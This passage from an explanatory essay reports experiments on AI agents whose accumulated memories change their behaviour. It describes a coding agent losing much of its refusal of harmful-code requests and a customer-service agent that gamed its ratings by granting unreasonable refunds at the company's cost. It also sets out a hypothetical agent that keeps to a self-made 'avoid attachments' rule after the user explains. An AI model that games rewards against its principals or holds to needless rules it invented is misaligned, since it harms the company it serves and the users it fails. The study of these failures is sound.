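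Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger change in a coding agent. The agent worked through a set of software problems three times and summarised the strategies it had used. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% before this to 54.4% with the summaries in its prompt. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

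Shao and colleagues then told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to make its own decision. Refusals rose to 66.9% and harmful results fell to 13.1%. This partial reversal suggests that the agent had been treating old strategies as instructions for the new request, but most of the drop in refusals remained.

### A refund that earned a high rating

In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent handled 100 simulated conversations and kept a memory of its actions and the ratings it received. The researchers tested it on ten requests every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until the sixtieth conversation, then suddenly became much worse. The researchers found in the logs that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. They said it had then begun to associate refunds with high ratings.

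This is the most vivid example of one episode turning into a tendency, but it comes from a single run with one model. It also began with a reward, whereas the older planners' lessons began with failures. A closer parallel is the workshop planner that succeeded with the lathe and then always tried it first.

A separate test gave several models invented histories in which a questionable action had always been rated highly. On average, the models chose an action that worked against the customer or the company 71.8% of the time. Telling them to treat the histories only as reference reduced this to 51.4%. They never chose such an action without the histories, so the tendency in this test depended on the text in the prompt.

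The refund agent may not have acquired a new preference. If it was already trying to earn high ratings, refunds were a means to that end, and its mistake was to pursue ratings at the company's expense. Telling the agent that refunds no longer affect its ratings would test this. Stopping the refunds would show that they had only been a means, while continuing them and accepting lower ratings as a result would suggest that they were an aim of their own. Shao and colleagues didn't run this test, and none of the other experiments described here included an equivalent.

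The same kind of test would work for a lesson that did come from a failure. Suppose an office agent emails a large file, the message bounces, and it stores the sentence "avoid attachments". Later, someone asks it to send a one-page form, and it sends a link instead. The lesson is overgeneral, much like the Soar robot's rule against the lift, because it leaves out the condition about size. If the user explains that the recipient can't open links and that the form is tiny, an agent with only an overgeneral lesson should attach the form. An agent that understood the explanation and still didn't send the form would be giving up its task to avoid an attachment.
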